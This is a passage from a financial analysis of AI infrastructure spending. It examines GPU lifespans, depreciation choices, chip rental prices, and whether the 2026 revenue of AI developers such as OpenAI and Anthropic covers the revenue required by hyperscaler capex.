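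All these figures also depend on the capex forecasts. Reuters (2026) reported in June that Goldman had raised its capex forecast for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet from $4.5 trillion to $5.3 trillion for fiscal years 2025 to 2030, after one round of quarterly results. That revision raises required revenue by 18%.

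## How long AI chips keep earning

The five-year asset life in the common basis is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. For $750 billion of capex, a 10% return and a 50% margin, the general formula gives:

| Years the assets earn | Required revenue per year ($bn) | Lifetime revenue ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 603 | 1,810 |
| 5 | 396 | 1,980 |
| 6 | 344 | 2,070 |
| 8 | 281 | 2,250 |

Cutting the chips' life from five years to three raises the annual requirement by $207 billion, while extending it from five to eight lowers the requirement by only about $115 billion.

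People who argue about how long a chip lasts often mean different things. Its physical life ends when it breaks. Its accounting life is the period over which the owner writes off its cost. Its economic life ends when the owner would make more money by switching it off or replacing it with a newer one. Only economic life belongs in the formula, which counts years of revenue.

### Chips rarely wear out

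Sayers (2026), in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, says that GPUs in data centres last one to three years because they run constantly, get hot and seldom receive maintenance. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces that claim to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet employee, and the failure data he collects suggest that GPUs last longer.

The most quoted failure data come from Meta, which recorded 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Faulty GPUs and their memory caused 220 of these, or about nine a year for every 100 chips. But Meta was counting interruptions, not chips that had to be replaced, and most memory errors clear after a restart. At Delta, an American research cluster, technicians replaced six cards in total, an annual rate of 0.36% for A100s (the generation before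 the H100) and 0.82% for H100s. The H100 figure covers only five months, so it is weak evidence about a chip's fifth year. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran almost 28,000 older chips hard for five and a half years, and 0.4% of them had a serious memory error.

Even if 9% of chips did fail each year, that would matter less than it sounds. If the owner replaced none of them, the revenue required in the first year would rise from $396 billion to $465 billion, slightly less than would be required if every chip lasted exactly four years.

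Cloud providers have usually retired chips that still worked. Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight.

### The write-off period

*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares the companies' latest annual reports. The reports don't list GPUs separately, so the figures are for servers and networking equipment in general.

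| Company | Write-off period for servers | Recent change | Effect on 2025 net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5–6 years | From 5 to 6 years in 2024; some equipment back to 5 in 2025 | –$1.0bn |
| Meta | 5–5.5 years | Most equipment to 5.5 years in 2025 | +$2.59bn |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | None stated | – |
| Microsoft | 2–6 years | None stated | – |

These periods were once commonly three or four years, but Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have all extended their estimates, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). Meta used four to five years as recently as 2023, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

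On 1 January 2025, Amazon cut the useful life it assumes for some of its equipment from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own assumption. In its annual report, Amazon (2026) attributes the change to faster technology development, particularly in AI. It had also booked a charge of about $920 million for other equipment it decided to retire early. If the equipment with the shorter assumed life does earn for five years instead of six, it must bring in 15% more revenue each year.

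In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the big technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming long lives for their equipment. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 this would overstate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta. Oracle declined to comment to Fortune (2025), and Meta didn't respond. Finviz's *Michael Burry Warns MSFT, GOOG, META Are Using 'Sinister' Accounting* reports larger estimates from him, including an average overstatement of 24% and a possible 48–62% at Oracle. It also reports his argument that AI chips should have a life of 2.5 years. In the general formula, that would raise required revenue to about $710 billion a year, 79% more than with a five-year life.

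Cooper isn't persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. Under accounting rules, an asset's life depends on how long the particular company expects to use it, so two companies with different replacement plans can correctly write off the same server at different speeds. That may explain some of the gap between Amazon, whose cloud customers can ask for newer chips, and Meta, which uses its chips mostly for its own products. A company that picks too long a life also has to book the missing cost later, as an early-retirement charge or higher depreciation. Cooper does criticize American rules for not requiring companies to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately, which can make the early charges too low.

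Chip makers and users have responded that old chips are still in heavy use. Zeoli reports that Nvidia's chief financial officer says A100s, on the market since 2020, run at full utilisation. Alphabet's infrastructure chief said much the same about seven- and eight-year-old TPUs in October 2025, shortly before Burry's post. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. All three companies benefit if investors believe that chips stay useful for many years.

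Rajgopal (2026) thinks in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that these replies miss part of the question. A chip that still works after six years may have earned most of its money in the first two. If so, spreading its cost evenly over six years overstates profits in the early years. A chip can also be a bad investment even if the company depreciates it sensibly.

Burry's $176 billion figure concerns when the companies report a cost they have already paid. Changing the write-off period doesn't move any cash or change what customers will pay, so required revenue changes only if the assets stop earning sooner or later than the analyst assumed.

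### What older chips rent for

Rental prices are better evidence of a chip's economic life than write-off periods. The H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, when it was scarce. The spot price fell to $4.77 by mid-2024 and $3.60 at the start of 2025, according to an index from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Zeoli cites. One-year contracts, which are usually cheaper, reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025.

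Rents then rose, with one-year contracts reaching $2.35 by March 2026 and the spot index $2.75 in mid-September. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the increase to soaring demand for Anthropic's models, growing use of open models and AI companies spending newly raised money. Customers paid more even though Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said of the H100's generation that once its successor shipped, "You couldn't give Hoppers away," as Dubach recounts. Despite the increase, the H100's rent has fallen by an average of nearly 30% a year since the summer of 2023.

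The A100 has a longer record. Amazon's cloud division began renting it out at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and six years later it rents for $1.02–1.58, a fall of 15–21% a year. Electricity and data-centre space cost its owner only about $0.40 an hour, so it is still well worth running. In August 2026 the AI cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029.

A broader index covers 17 chip models at 75 providers. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives these median on-demand prices:

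| Chips | October 2024 ($ per hour) | November 2026 ($ per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Released in 2024 or later | 2.12 | 5.45 |
| Released from 2020 to 2023 | 1.35 | 1.60 |
| Older | 1.77 | 1.06 |

Expensive new chip models added to the list probably explain much of the rise in the first row, because each month's median covers whatever providers offer that month. The oldest chips lost about 22% a year, despite the shortage.

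Old chips keep earning partly because their owners can move them to less demanding work. Companies need the newest chips in huge, tightly connected clusters to train the largest models, but they can often serve a finished model to customers with fewer, older chips. Digital Citizen reports that customers still use the H100 widely for both training and serving. A chip bought for training can therefore be used to serve models in later years, as long as there is enough demand from users.

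I worry more about demand for old chips than about hardware failures. The A100s rented out today date from a time when companies bought far fewer chips. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are spending almost five times as much in 2026 as in 2023, and all of those servers will be old at about the same time. Whether they still earn money in 2031 depends on how fast demand grows, which we can't predict from the A100's history.

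Resale prices would be a useful second test, but Rajgopal describes the market for used AI chips as thin, with prices that swing as the market moves between shortage and glut. He adds that a chip may be worth far more in use at a company like Meta than to any buyer.

A data centre owner may replace a chip that still covers its running costs. Suppose the site has no spare electricity, and an old chip earns $1 an hour after running costs, while a new one drawing the same power would earn $3. At 6,132 hours a year, or 70% use, swapping them brings in an extra $12,300. If the new chip costs $40,000 and lasts five years, the swap needs to bring in about $10,600 a year to return 10%, so the owner would gain by replacing the old chip. With power to spare, the owner would keep both. New chips may also need different cooling and power equipment, as Rajgopal points out, which favours leaving the old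 ones in place.

### When revenue per chip falls every year

Since real rents tend to fall, the next table keeps the five-year life but lets revenue decline at a constant rate.

| Fall in revenue per year | First year ($bn) | Fifth year ($bn) | Five-year total ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 396 | 396 | 1,980 |
| 10% | 474 | 311 | 1,940 |
| 20% | 565 | 231 | 1,900 |
| 30% | 670 | 161 | 1,860 |

If revenue declines each year, the total the owners need falls slightly because the money arrives sooner. But at a decline of 20% a year, close to the A100's record, they need $565 billion in the first year, as much as if revenue stayed level and the chips lasted only 3.2 years.

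A steady decline in revenue also explains why chips have a limited economic life. Suppose running costs stay at $198 billion a year, half of the $396 billion. The revenue required in the first year is still $565 billion, but after falling 20% a year it leaves only $33 billion after running costs in the fifth. In the sixth year, revenue would be $185 billion, and the owner would lose money by keeping the chips on. An analyst who has already shortened the asset life to allow for falling rents would count the decline twice by also deducting 20% a year.

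When revenue per server falls over time, each server has to earn more of its total in its early years. Suppose all capex by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta since 2023 went to AI servers. If each server earns the same amount every year, the general formula gives required revenue of $434 billion for 2026 and $819 billion for 2027. If revenue per server instead falls 20% a year, the requirement rises to about $540 billion and $980 billion, because most of the servers are still in their early years.

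Falling rents also make idle time more expensive. If rents fall 20% while a chip waits a year for a building or a power connection, the wait costs its owner 27% of the chip's value, even if the chip then works for a full five years. At the end of 2025, assets not yet in service made up about 23% of Alphabet's property and equipment at cost, according to accounts reproduced by edgar.tools (2026). The equivalent figure for Meta was 22%, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. Both figures include unfinished buildings as well as servers.

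Zeoli calculates the return on a single H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. At 70% use and the rental prices of the time, it earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. He assumes it earns about $12,000 a year for the next three. The return is about 48% a year, or about 35% if the chip had failed after three years.

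Other buyers will have done worse. At the October 2025 contract price of $1.70 an hour, the same $40,000 chip at 70% use would earn slightly less than $40,000 in five years. At the March 2026 price of $2.35, it would return about 15% a year. Five months of price changes would be enough to turn a poor investment into a good one, although anyone buying in 2025 would presumably have paid less for the chip.

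On this evidence, Zeoli accepts a six-year life but objects to spreading the cost evenly. With an even write-off, depreciation is $6,667 a year, or 21% of the H100's cash earnings in the first year and 56% in the sixth. In a fleet that grows by 75% a year, most chips are new, so depreciation equals only 29% of the fleet's cash earnings. If the fleet stopped growing, that share would rise to 40% and reported margins would shrink by about ten percentage points, even if no chip failed and no company changed its estimates. Lenders are more cautious, and typically require loans secured on GPUs to be repaid within three to five years.

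The price of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) is a poor guide to how quickly a chip loses its earning power, because revenue per chip also depends on how many tokens the chip processes. Dubach fears a much faster loss of value because the price of processing a million tokens at the level of GPT-3 fell from about $20 in 2020 to $0.07 in early 2026. But better software and smaller models let the same chip process far more tokens, and H100 rents rose in early 2026 while tokens kept getting cheaper.

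### Buildings and power last longer

Chips are only part of the $750 billion. At the end of 2025, about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure was servers and networking equipment, and the rest was mostly data-centre land and buildings. Meta had $98 billion of servers and network assets and $56 billion of buildings. These balances built up over many years and probably understate the share of new spending that goes on servers, because companies remove old servers from the books while the buildings stay.

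Power and cooling equipment lasts longer than servers but not as long as buildings. Amazon writes off what it calls heavy equipment, which supports its data centres and warehouses, over 10 to 13 years, and its buildings over as many as 40. Suppose that 65% of capex goes to servers (Alphabet's recent share), 15% to power and cooling equipment that lasts 12 years, and 20% to buildings that last 25 years.

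| Server life | Required revenue if everything lasts as long as the servers ($bn a year) | Blended requirement ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 603 | 458 |
| 5 years | 396 | 323 |
| 6 years | 344 | 290 |
| 8 years | 281 | 249 |

If servers last five years, the blended requirement is $323 billion, of which about $257 billion pays for the servers. If the revenue from the servers also falls by 20% a year, the first year's requirement rises to about $433 billion. These two corrections largely cancel, so $396 billion is a better approximation than one would expect from its crude assumptions.

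If nobody installs new chips in the buildings after five years, the buildings stop earning when the servers do, and the owner will have needed $396 billion a year from the start.

Microsoft extended the estimated life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, effective July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026). As a result, more of its future data-centre leases will count as operating leases, which Microsoft leaves out of capex, and its capex guidance for 2026 became about $175 billion. Its investment plans hadn't changed. Using the new guidance in the formula will give a lower required revenue, even though Microsoft still has to pay rent on those leases.

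### Which years have to pay

A server bought in 2026 will have to earn back most of its cost between 2027 and 2031. In the blended example, if revenue stays level, the owners recover 82% of the $750 billion by the end of 2031, measured in today's money. About 4% depends on revenue from 2040 or later, and all of that is for buildings. If revenue from the servers falls by 20% a year, their owners recover 59% of the servers' cost in the first two years.

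So the buyer has to be roughly right about demand in the late 2020s, but demand in the 2040s hardly matters. The same is true of next year's purchases, with the window one year later, and a company that plans to keep buying until 2045 can change its mind in any year before then. A buyer might also accept a loss on the first chips to gain a position that becomes profitable later. But chip prices don't reflect that motive, and a buyer who expects AI to matter a great deal in 2045 still has good reason to wait for the chips of 2044.

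The companies have made some commitments that last much longer. Amazon has contracts for about 200 million megawatt-hours of electricity, with an average of 16 years left to run, though it can generally cancel them by paying a penalty. Alphabet has committed to $58.5 billion in future payments on leases, mainly for data centres, that have not yet begun and will last for up to 25 years. In January 2026 it also agreed to a power contract that will cost $9.9 billion between 2027 and 2047. That is about half a billion dollars a year, or 0.25% of its planned capex for 2026.

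## What AI companies earn and keep

By a generous estimate, customers will spend about $200 billion on AI in 2026, four times as much as in 2025. Cahn's estimates of the revenue required over the servers' lifetimes imply that $328 billion is due in 2026 if the servers last five years. Revenue would cover about 60% of that, up from about 30% in 2025. But the amount due nearly doubles in 2027, and OpenAI still spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns.

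### Revenue from 2023 to 2026

The most reliable figures come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with American regulators before selling shares to the public in November. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third.

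| Year | OpenAI ($bn) | Anthropic ($bn) | Both ($bn) | All AI revenue, rough estimate ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | under 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2024 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 4 | 12 |
| 2025 | 13 | 4.6 | 18 | 50 |
| 2026 | 35 | 53 | 88 | 200 |

OpenAI's figures for 2023 to 2025 are from press reports. Anthropic's 2024 figure is an estimate. InterCapital puts Anthropic's run-rate at $87 million in January 2024. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, notes that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024, so revenue in that 2024 quarter must have been about $0.2 billion. The 2026 figures assume that both companies' sales stay at their autumn level until the end of the year.

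The last column is much less certain. Its 2025 figure is the midpoint of the $40–60 billion industry-wide estimate that Dubach cites. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 35% of that total, and the 2023 and 2024 figures assume they had the same share in those years.

The 2026 figure is based on a calculation by Robert Bittencourt of the investment firm Apollo. He thinks AI revenue must grow 2.3 to 2.6 times a year to reach $1.5–2 trillion by the end of 2028, according to *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist* (Pringle, 2026). This implies he puts current revenue at about $290 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined run-rate of $130 billion, and their 2026 sales will be about 68% of that. Applying the same percentage to $290 billion gives $200 billion. More than half of that $200 billion would have to come from other developers, cloud companies' own AI services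 and AI features in ordinary software, and few of those sellers publish figures.

### Counting the same dollar twice

Run-rates make the industry look bigger than a year's sales would. Sacra estimates Anthropic's run-rate at $80 billion in October, but the company's revenue over the twelve months to September was only $35 billion. OpenAI reported annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of September, although four times its third-quarter revenue is $40 billion. Growth during the quarter explains part of the difference. But *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) explains that OpenAI also projects how much customers will use its products over a year, so its figure is partly a forecast.

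Adding developers' revenue to cloud companies' revenue counts some money twice. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, which Amazon, Google and its other suppliers book as sales. Adding that to Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion gives almost $27 billion, though its customers paid only $17 billion. Microsoft said in January 2025 that its AI business had passed a run-rate of $13 billion, about three times what OpenAI and Anthropic together had sold in 2024. Microsoft's figure presumably included OpenAI's payments for computing.

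OpenAI and Anthropic also count sales through partners differently. When a company buys Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. Cahn's requirement is for what end customers pay, so it should be compared with the full price, and the figures in OpenAI's column of the table are somewhat too low.

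Broad market forecasts can be much less accurate. According to Pringle, the bank UBS expects AI revenue to grow 30% a year for six years and reach $3.1 trillion in 2030. This implies AI revenue of about $640 billion in 2024, more than 150 times what OpenAI and Anthropic earned that year. UBS must be including sales of chips, servers and other equipment, which are costs the required revenue is supposed to cover.

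Investors' money can also come back to them as sales. Amazon committed another $25 billion of equity to Anthropic in April 2026, according to InterCapital, and Anthropic buys computing from Amazon. Google also owns part of Anthropic, which has committed to buy at least $121 billion of hosting from Google. If Anthropic paid these suppliers with the money they invested, their cloud revenue would rise even if Anthropic's own customers had bought nothing.

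Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, after paying for computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. OpenAI, by contrast, had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so investors paid for about half of what it spent. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI recently completed the first part of its new funding round, raising $11 billion, about as much as it lost that quarter.

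These investments also produce large accounting gains and losses that do not come from selling AI. Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter, according to Amazon accounts quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that an investor's gain can be recorded as a charge by the company that issued the securities. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that reflects the rising value of its convertible notes and similar instruments. Its operating loss was $1.3 billion.

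Some of the payoff never appears as AI sales. Meta has to recover the cost of its servers mainly through better advertising and lower costs. With a 10% return, a 50% margin and a five-year life, its planned capex of about $140 billion for 2026 requires $74 billion a year in revenue. If Meta earns it, the money will show up as advertising revenue, and outsiders won't be able to tell how much of it AI brought in. The count also omits the time that AI coding tools save the hyperscalers' own engineers. The $200 billion may therefore understate what the servers earn, even if it counts some sales twice.

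### What is left after costs

The general formula has used a cash margin of 50% so far. The table shows what the two developers kept in 2026. Adjusted margins leave out costs such as share-based pay and, for Anthropic, charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

| | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($bn) | 11.6 | 17.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
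| Share left after all computing, including training | 52% | 42% | – | – |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | –150% | –109% |
| Operating margin | 8% | –3% | – | –135% |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after deducting the cost of serving customers, but not the cost of training new models. Anthropic's gross margin is probably higher than 42%, because that figure also deducts training costs. If training made up a third of the computing bill, for example, 61% of revenue would remain after paying for the computing that serves customers. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter. That now looks too low, since Anthropic kept 52% even after paying for training.

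Leaving out training costs makes an AI developer look more profitable than it is. A company that stopped training would have much better margins for a while, but customers would soon move to a rival's newer model. Training is therefore more like a regular operating cost than an investment in expansion, at least while competition stays this close.

Anthropic's margin fell in the third quarter because it bought $5 billion of computing on short contracts, which cost much more than its long-term deals. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. The expensive short contracts suggest that computing is still scarce, which is good for data centre owners but bad for developers, who have to pay more for it while charging less.

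Neither company's margin is comparable to Cahn's 50%, which covers every company between the customer and the data centre. Anthropic's spending on training is income for the company that owns the servers.

This combined margin also depends on what the data centre owner keeps. Amazon's cloud division had an operating margin of about 35% in 2025. Adding back depreciation would probably raise it to around 50%, but the division also pays for sales teams and hundreds of other services. So we assume that a company that mostly rents out AI chips keeps more, at 70% of the computing bill after electricity, staff and maintenance.

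In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing. The data centre owner would keep 41 of those 58 cents, and Anthropic's adjusted profit was another 15 cents. The combined margin is 56%, a little higher than Cahn assumes. If we also deduct share-based pay and the donations, it falls to about 37%.

OpenAI's adjusted costs were $20.9 billion. If 55% of that was computing, roughly the proportion at Anthropic, data centre owners would have kept about $8 billion while OpenAI lost $10.9 billion. OpenAI's customers didn't cover its running costs, and investors paid the entire cost of the capital. On the adjusted figures, the combined margin across OpenAI and Anthropic is about 25%, or 33% if computing was 70% of OpenAI's costs.

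If the margin is 25% instead of 50%, the revenue required on $750 billion of capex rises from $396 billion a year to about $790 billion. A 25% margin is probably too pessimistic a forecast, because OpenAI's margin improved from –150% to –109% in one quarter. A 50% margin is plausible if most of the industry comes to resemble Anthropic, but the industry as a whole doesn't earn that margin in 2026.

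### Which purchases have paid off

The next table spreads each of Cahn's four lifetime requirements evenly over the five years after the year of purchase to show how much revenue is needed each year.

| Year | Revenue due ($bn) | AI revenue, rough estimate ($bn) | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 2025 | 160 | 50 | 31% |
| 2026 | 328 | 200 | 61% |
| 2027 | 628 | – | – |

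AI revenue covered twice as large a share of the amount due in 2026 as in 2025, even though the amount due also doubled. This is the best evidence that the build-out is starting to pay off. Revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic alone would have covered 27% of the amount due in 2026, up from 11% in 2025. If the required return were 10%, the amount due in 2026 would rise to $433 billion and the share covered by all AI revenue would fall to 46%.

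To earn the full $628 billion in 2027, the industry would have to quadruple its run-rate during the year, from $290 billion to almost $1.2 trillion, because the early months bring in much less than the later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run-rate grew by about 30% between July and the autumn, a pace that would multiply it by roughly 2.2 in a year. If the whole industry grew at that pace, it would earn about $440 billion in 2027, or 70% of the $628 billion due.

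Nobody can trace a customer's payment to a server bought in a particular year, so one way to judge each year's investment separately is to use revenue to pay off the oldest first. The last column of this table assumes that revenue stays at $290 billion a year from 2027 on.

| Vintage | Lifetime requirement ($bn) | Due by the end of 2026 ($bn) | Position if revenue stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
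| 2023 | 200 | 120 | Already covered |
| 2024 | 600 | 240 | Covered by the end of 2028 |
| 2025 | 840 | 168 | About three-quarters covered when it retires |
| 2026 | 1,500 | 0 | About a fifth covered when it retires |

The 2023 purchases look safe, and the 2024 purchases probably do too. The 2025 purchases need modest growth. Nearly everything depends on the 2026 purchases, which have barely started earning and whose requirement is almost as large as that of the other three years combined.

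To cover all four vintages by the end of 2031, revenue would have to grow by about 38% a year from its 2026 level, reaching nearly $1 trillion. To also earn a 10% return, it would have to grow by 55% a year. Both rates are far below the industry's growth in 2026. But most of the revenue in 2031 would come from chips bought after 2026, and it would have to pay for those chips too. If the companies spend $1 trillion a year on AI from 2027, customers would need to pay $2 trillion a year by 2032 to cover Cahn's requirement, which means growth of 47% a year for six years.

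These results depend heavily on the broad estimate of AI revenue. If 2026 revenue is actually $150 billion, the industry covers 46% of what is due. It would cover about the same share with revenue of $200 billion and a required return of 10%. A combined margin of 25% would double the requirements.

### How well people have forecast revenue

People who expected AI revenue to disappoint have mostly been wrong. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue run-rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

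Anthropic has also beaten its own plans. In the summer, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reported that the company's $65 billion run-rate was already a third of what it had projected for 2028. Its operating profit for the second quarter was $974 million, above the projected $559 million reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*.

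The forecasts were less accurate in the second half of the year. SemiAnalysis expected Anthropic's third-quarter profit to exceed $1 billion, but Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million. The forecast looks better against Anthropic's adjusted profit, which was about $2.5 billion. According to Landymore, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Insiders attribute this largely to a disappointing launch of its GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI points to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*).

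Two flat months aren't much evidence, especially since OpenAI's revenue grew almost 50% in the previous quarter. But Anthropic is slowing too. It added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, the first time it had added less than in the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes this to weaker models relative to competitors, and possibly to the season. He expects growth to pick up. Sacra's estimates of Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, a pace that would still multiply revenue by 2.3 in a year.

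Williams (2026) writes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that the biggest open question is why Anthropic's revenue didn't grow faster in the third quarter. If the slowdown is temporary, the company can easily afford the computing it has ordered, but if demand for its coding tools is close to saturation, it could struggle to pay for it. The customer data support the first explanation, though not conclusively. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, and customers outside the five largest provided 79% of third-quarter revenue. Existing customers' spending had also grown about ninefold, but that growth can't continue for long because few companies can keep increasing a large bill that quickly.

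### Fixed bills and free customers

Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that $447.5 billion of this is due before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2027. Anthropic's customers have committed to far less, with $13.8 billion in contracted revenue still to be earned at the end of September. They can also leave at any time, according to the headline of Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

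This weakens Goldman's argument that signed contracts will pay for the data centres, because Anthropic still has to find most of the customers it needs to pay for its long contracts with hyperscalers. Anthropic's commitments are about half the size of the $1.69 trillion backlog at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, although it owes some of the money to other suppliers and signed some of the deals later.

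In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $1.72 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, $69.8 billion of computing would require about $120 billion of revenue over the year to September 2027. Its revenue run-rate would have to slightly more than double over that year, which is about its current pace of growth. If growth stopped, Anthropic could keep paying the hyperscalers for a while, but the money would come from its investors. It had $147 billion of cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, and raised $81 billion by selling shares in November.

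Bittencourt estimates that, across the industry, each gigawatt of AI computing costs about $7 billion a year to own and run, and that end users must pay $20 billion a year for it so that the cloud company, model developer and application company can each earn a margin. Goldman's target return requires the cloud company to take in $11.6 billion per gigawatt, and multiplying that by Anthropic's ratio of 1.72 also gives about $20 billion. End users would then have to pay up to $2 trillion a year for the 100 gigawatts that Apollo expects by the end of 2028. Bittencourt thinks this is achievable given recent growth, but that it gets harder as revenue rises.

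The newsletter writer Ed Zitron, one of the industry's harshest critics as of September 2026, has long argued that generative AI costs more to provide than customers will pay, and that headline run-rates hide this. OpenAI's accounts fit his argument well. Anthropic's are harder for him to explain, because the company took in more cash than it spent on its operations while growing more than tenfold in a year. Some of Anthropic's customers are surely start-ups spending their own investors' money, as a critic could point out, but they seem unlikely to account for most of the revenue from its 11,900 large customers.

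Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's, makes a more moderate case. He expects AI to generate $660 billion of revenue in 2030 but to need almost $780 billion to cover its costs and satisfy investors. He expects this shortfall because companies take time to put AI to use, competition holds prices down and chips quickly become obsolete. The return on invested capital would be about 4%, roughly what investors could get from long-dated US government bonds without the risk. After tax, the shortfall would be about 12% of all the capital invested in AI and 18% of the capital provided by shareholders, so he thinks a meaningful fall in AI share prices is possible.

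Both of Zandi's revenue figures look low. On the common basis of $53 of revenue a year per $100 of assets, $780 billion pays for about $1.5 trillion of assets, roughly what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will have spent between 2023 and 2026 alone. He must be assuming higher margins, longer-lived assets or a narrower definition of AI investment. If the industry's run-rate really is $290 billion, reaching $660 billion by the end of 2030 would take only 23% growth a year. At 50% a year, it would get there in early 2029.

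A slowdown as sharp as the one Zandi expects would do more damage if spending stayed high. If the companies spend $1 trillion a year from 2027, they would need about $1.7 trillion of revenue in 2030 by Cahn's method. Revenue of $660 billion would cover only about 40% of that, a smaller share than in 2026.

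## From revenue to customers, wages and jobs

A required revenue of $650 billion or $6 trillion is hard to picture, so analysts divide it by a price to get the implied adoption, which is the number of users, tasks or jobs that would bring in that revenue. The table spreads several revenue figures over the same groups. Its first row uses the rough estimate of the AI industry's run-rate in autumn 2026.

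| Revenue per year | Per iPhone user per month ($) | Per US worker per year ($) | Share of US wages | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $290bn (run-rate, 2026) | 15 | 1,800 | 3% | 0.2% |
| $650bn (JPMorgan) | 35 | 4,100 | 6% | 0.5% |
| $2tn (Bain, 2025) | 107 | 12,600 | 19% | 1.6% |
| $6tn (Bain, 2026) | 321 | 37,900 | 56% | 4.7% |

*Modeling Ghost GDP* lists 158.4 million American workers outside farming with an average wage of $67,920, so together they earn about $10.8 trillion a year. World output in 2026 is just above $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the International Monetary Fund's October forecasts.

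The two American columns look alarming partly because they compare the whole world's payments for AI with figures for the United States alone. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If American customers paid a quarter of the $6 trillion, their payments would equal 14% of US wages instead of 56%.

### Users and office seats

JPMorgan made the best-known conversion itself. Its $650 billion a year equals $34.72 a month from every iPhone user or $180 a month from every Netflix subscriber, according to 3DTested's *$650 billion in annual revenue required to deliver 10 percent return*. The Netflix figure is higher only because Netflix has just over 300 million subscribers, compared with about 1.5 billion iPhone users.

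These comparisons show how large $650 billion is, but they are not forecasts of who will pay it. Many iPhone users will never pay for AI, and businesses would probably pay most of it. A bank that spends $50 million a year on AI agents provides as much revenue as about 120,000 people paying $35 a month. The $35 is also too low, because JPMorgan assumed that the data centres never wear out. If they last five years and the margin is 50%, the figure rises to $144 a month.

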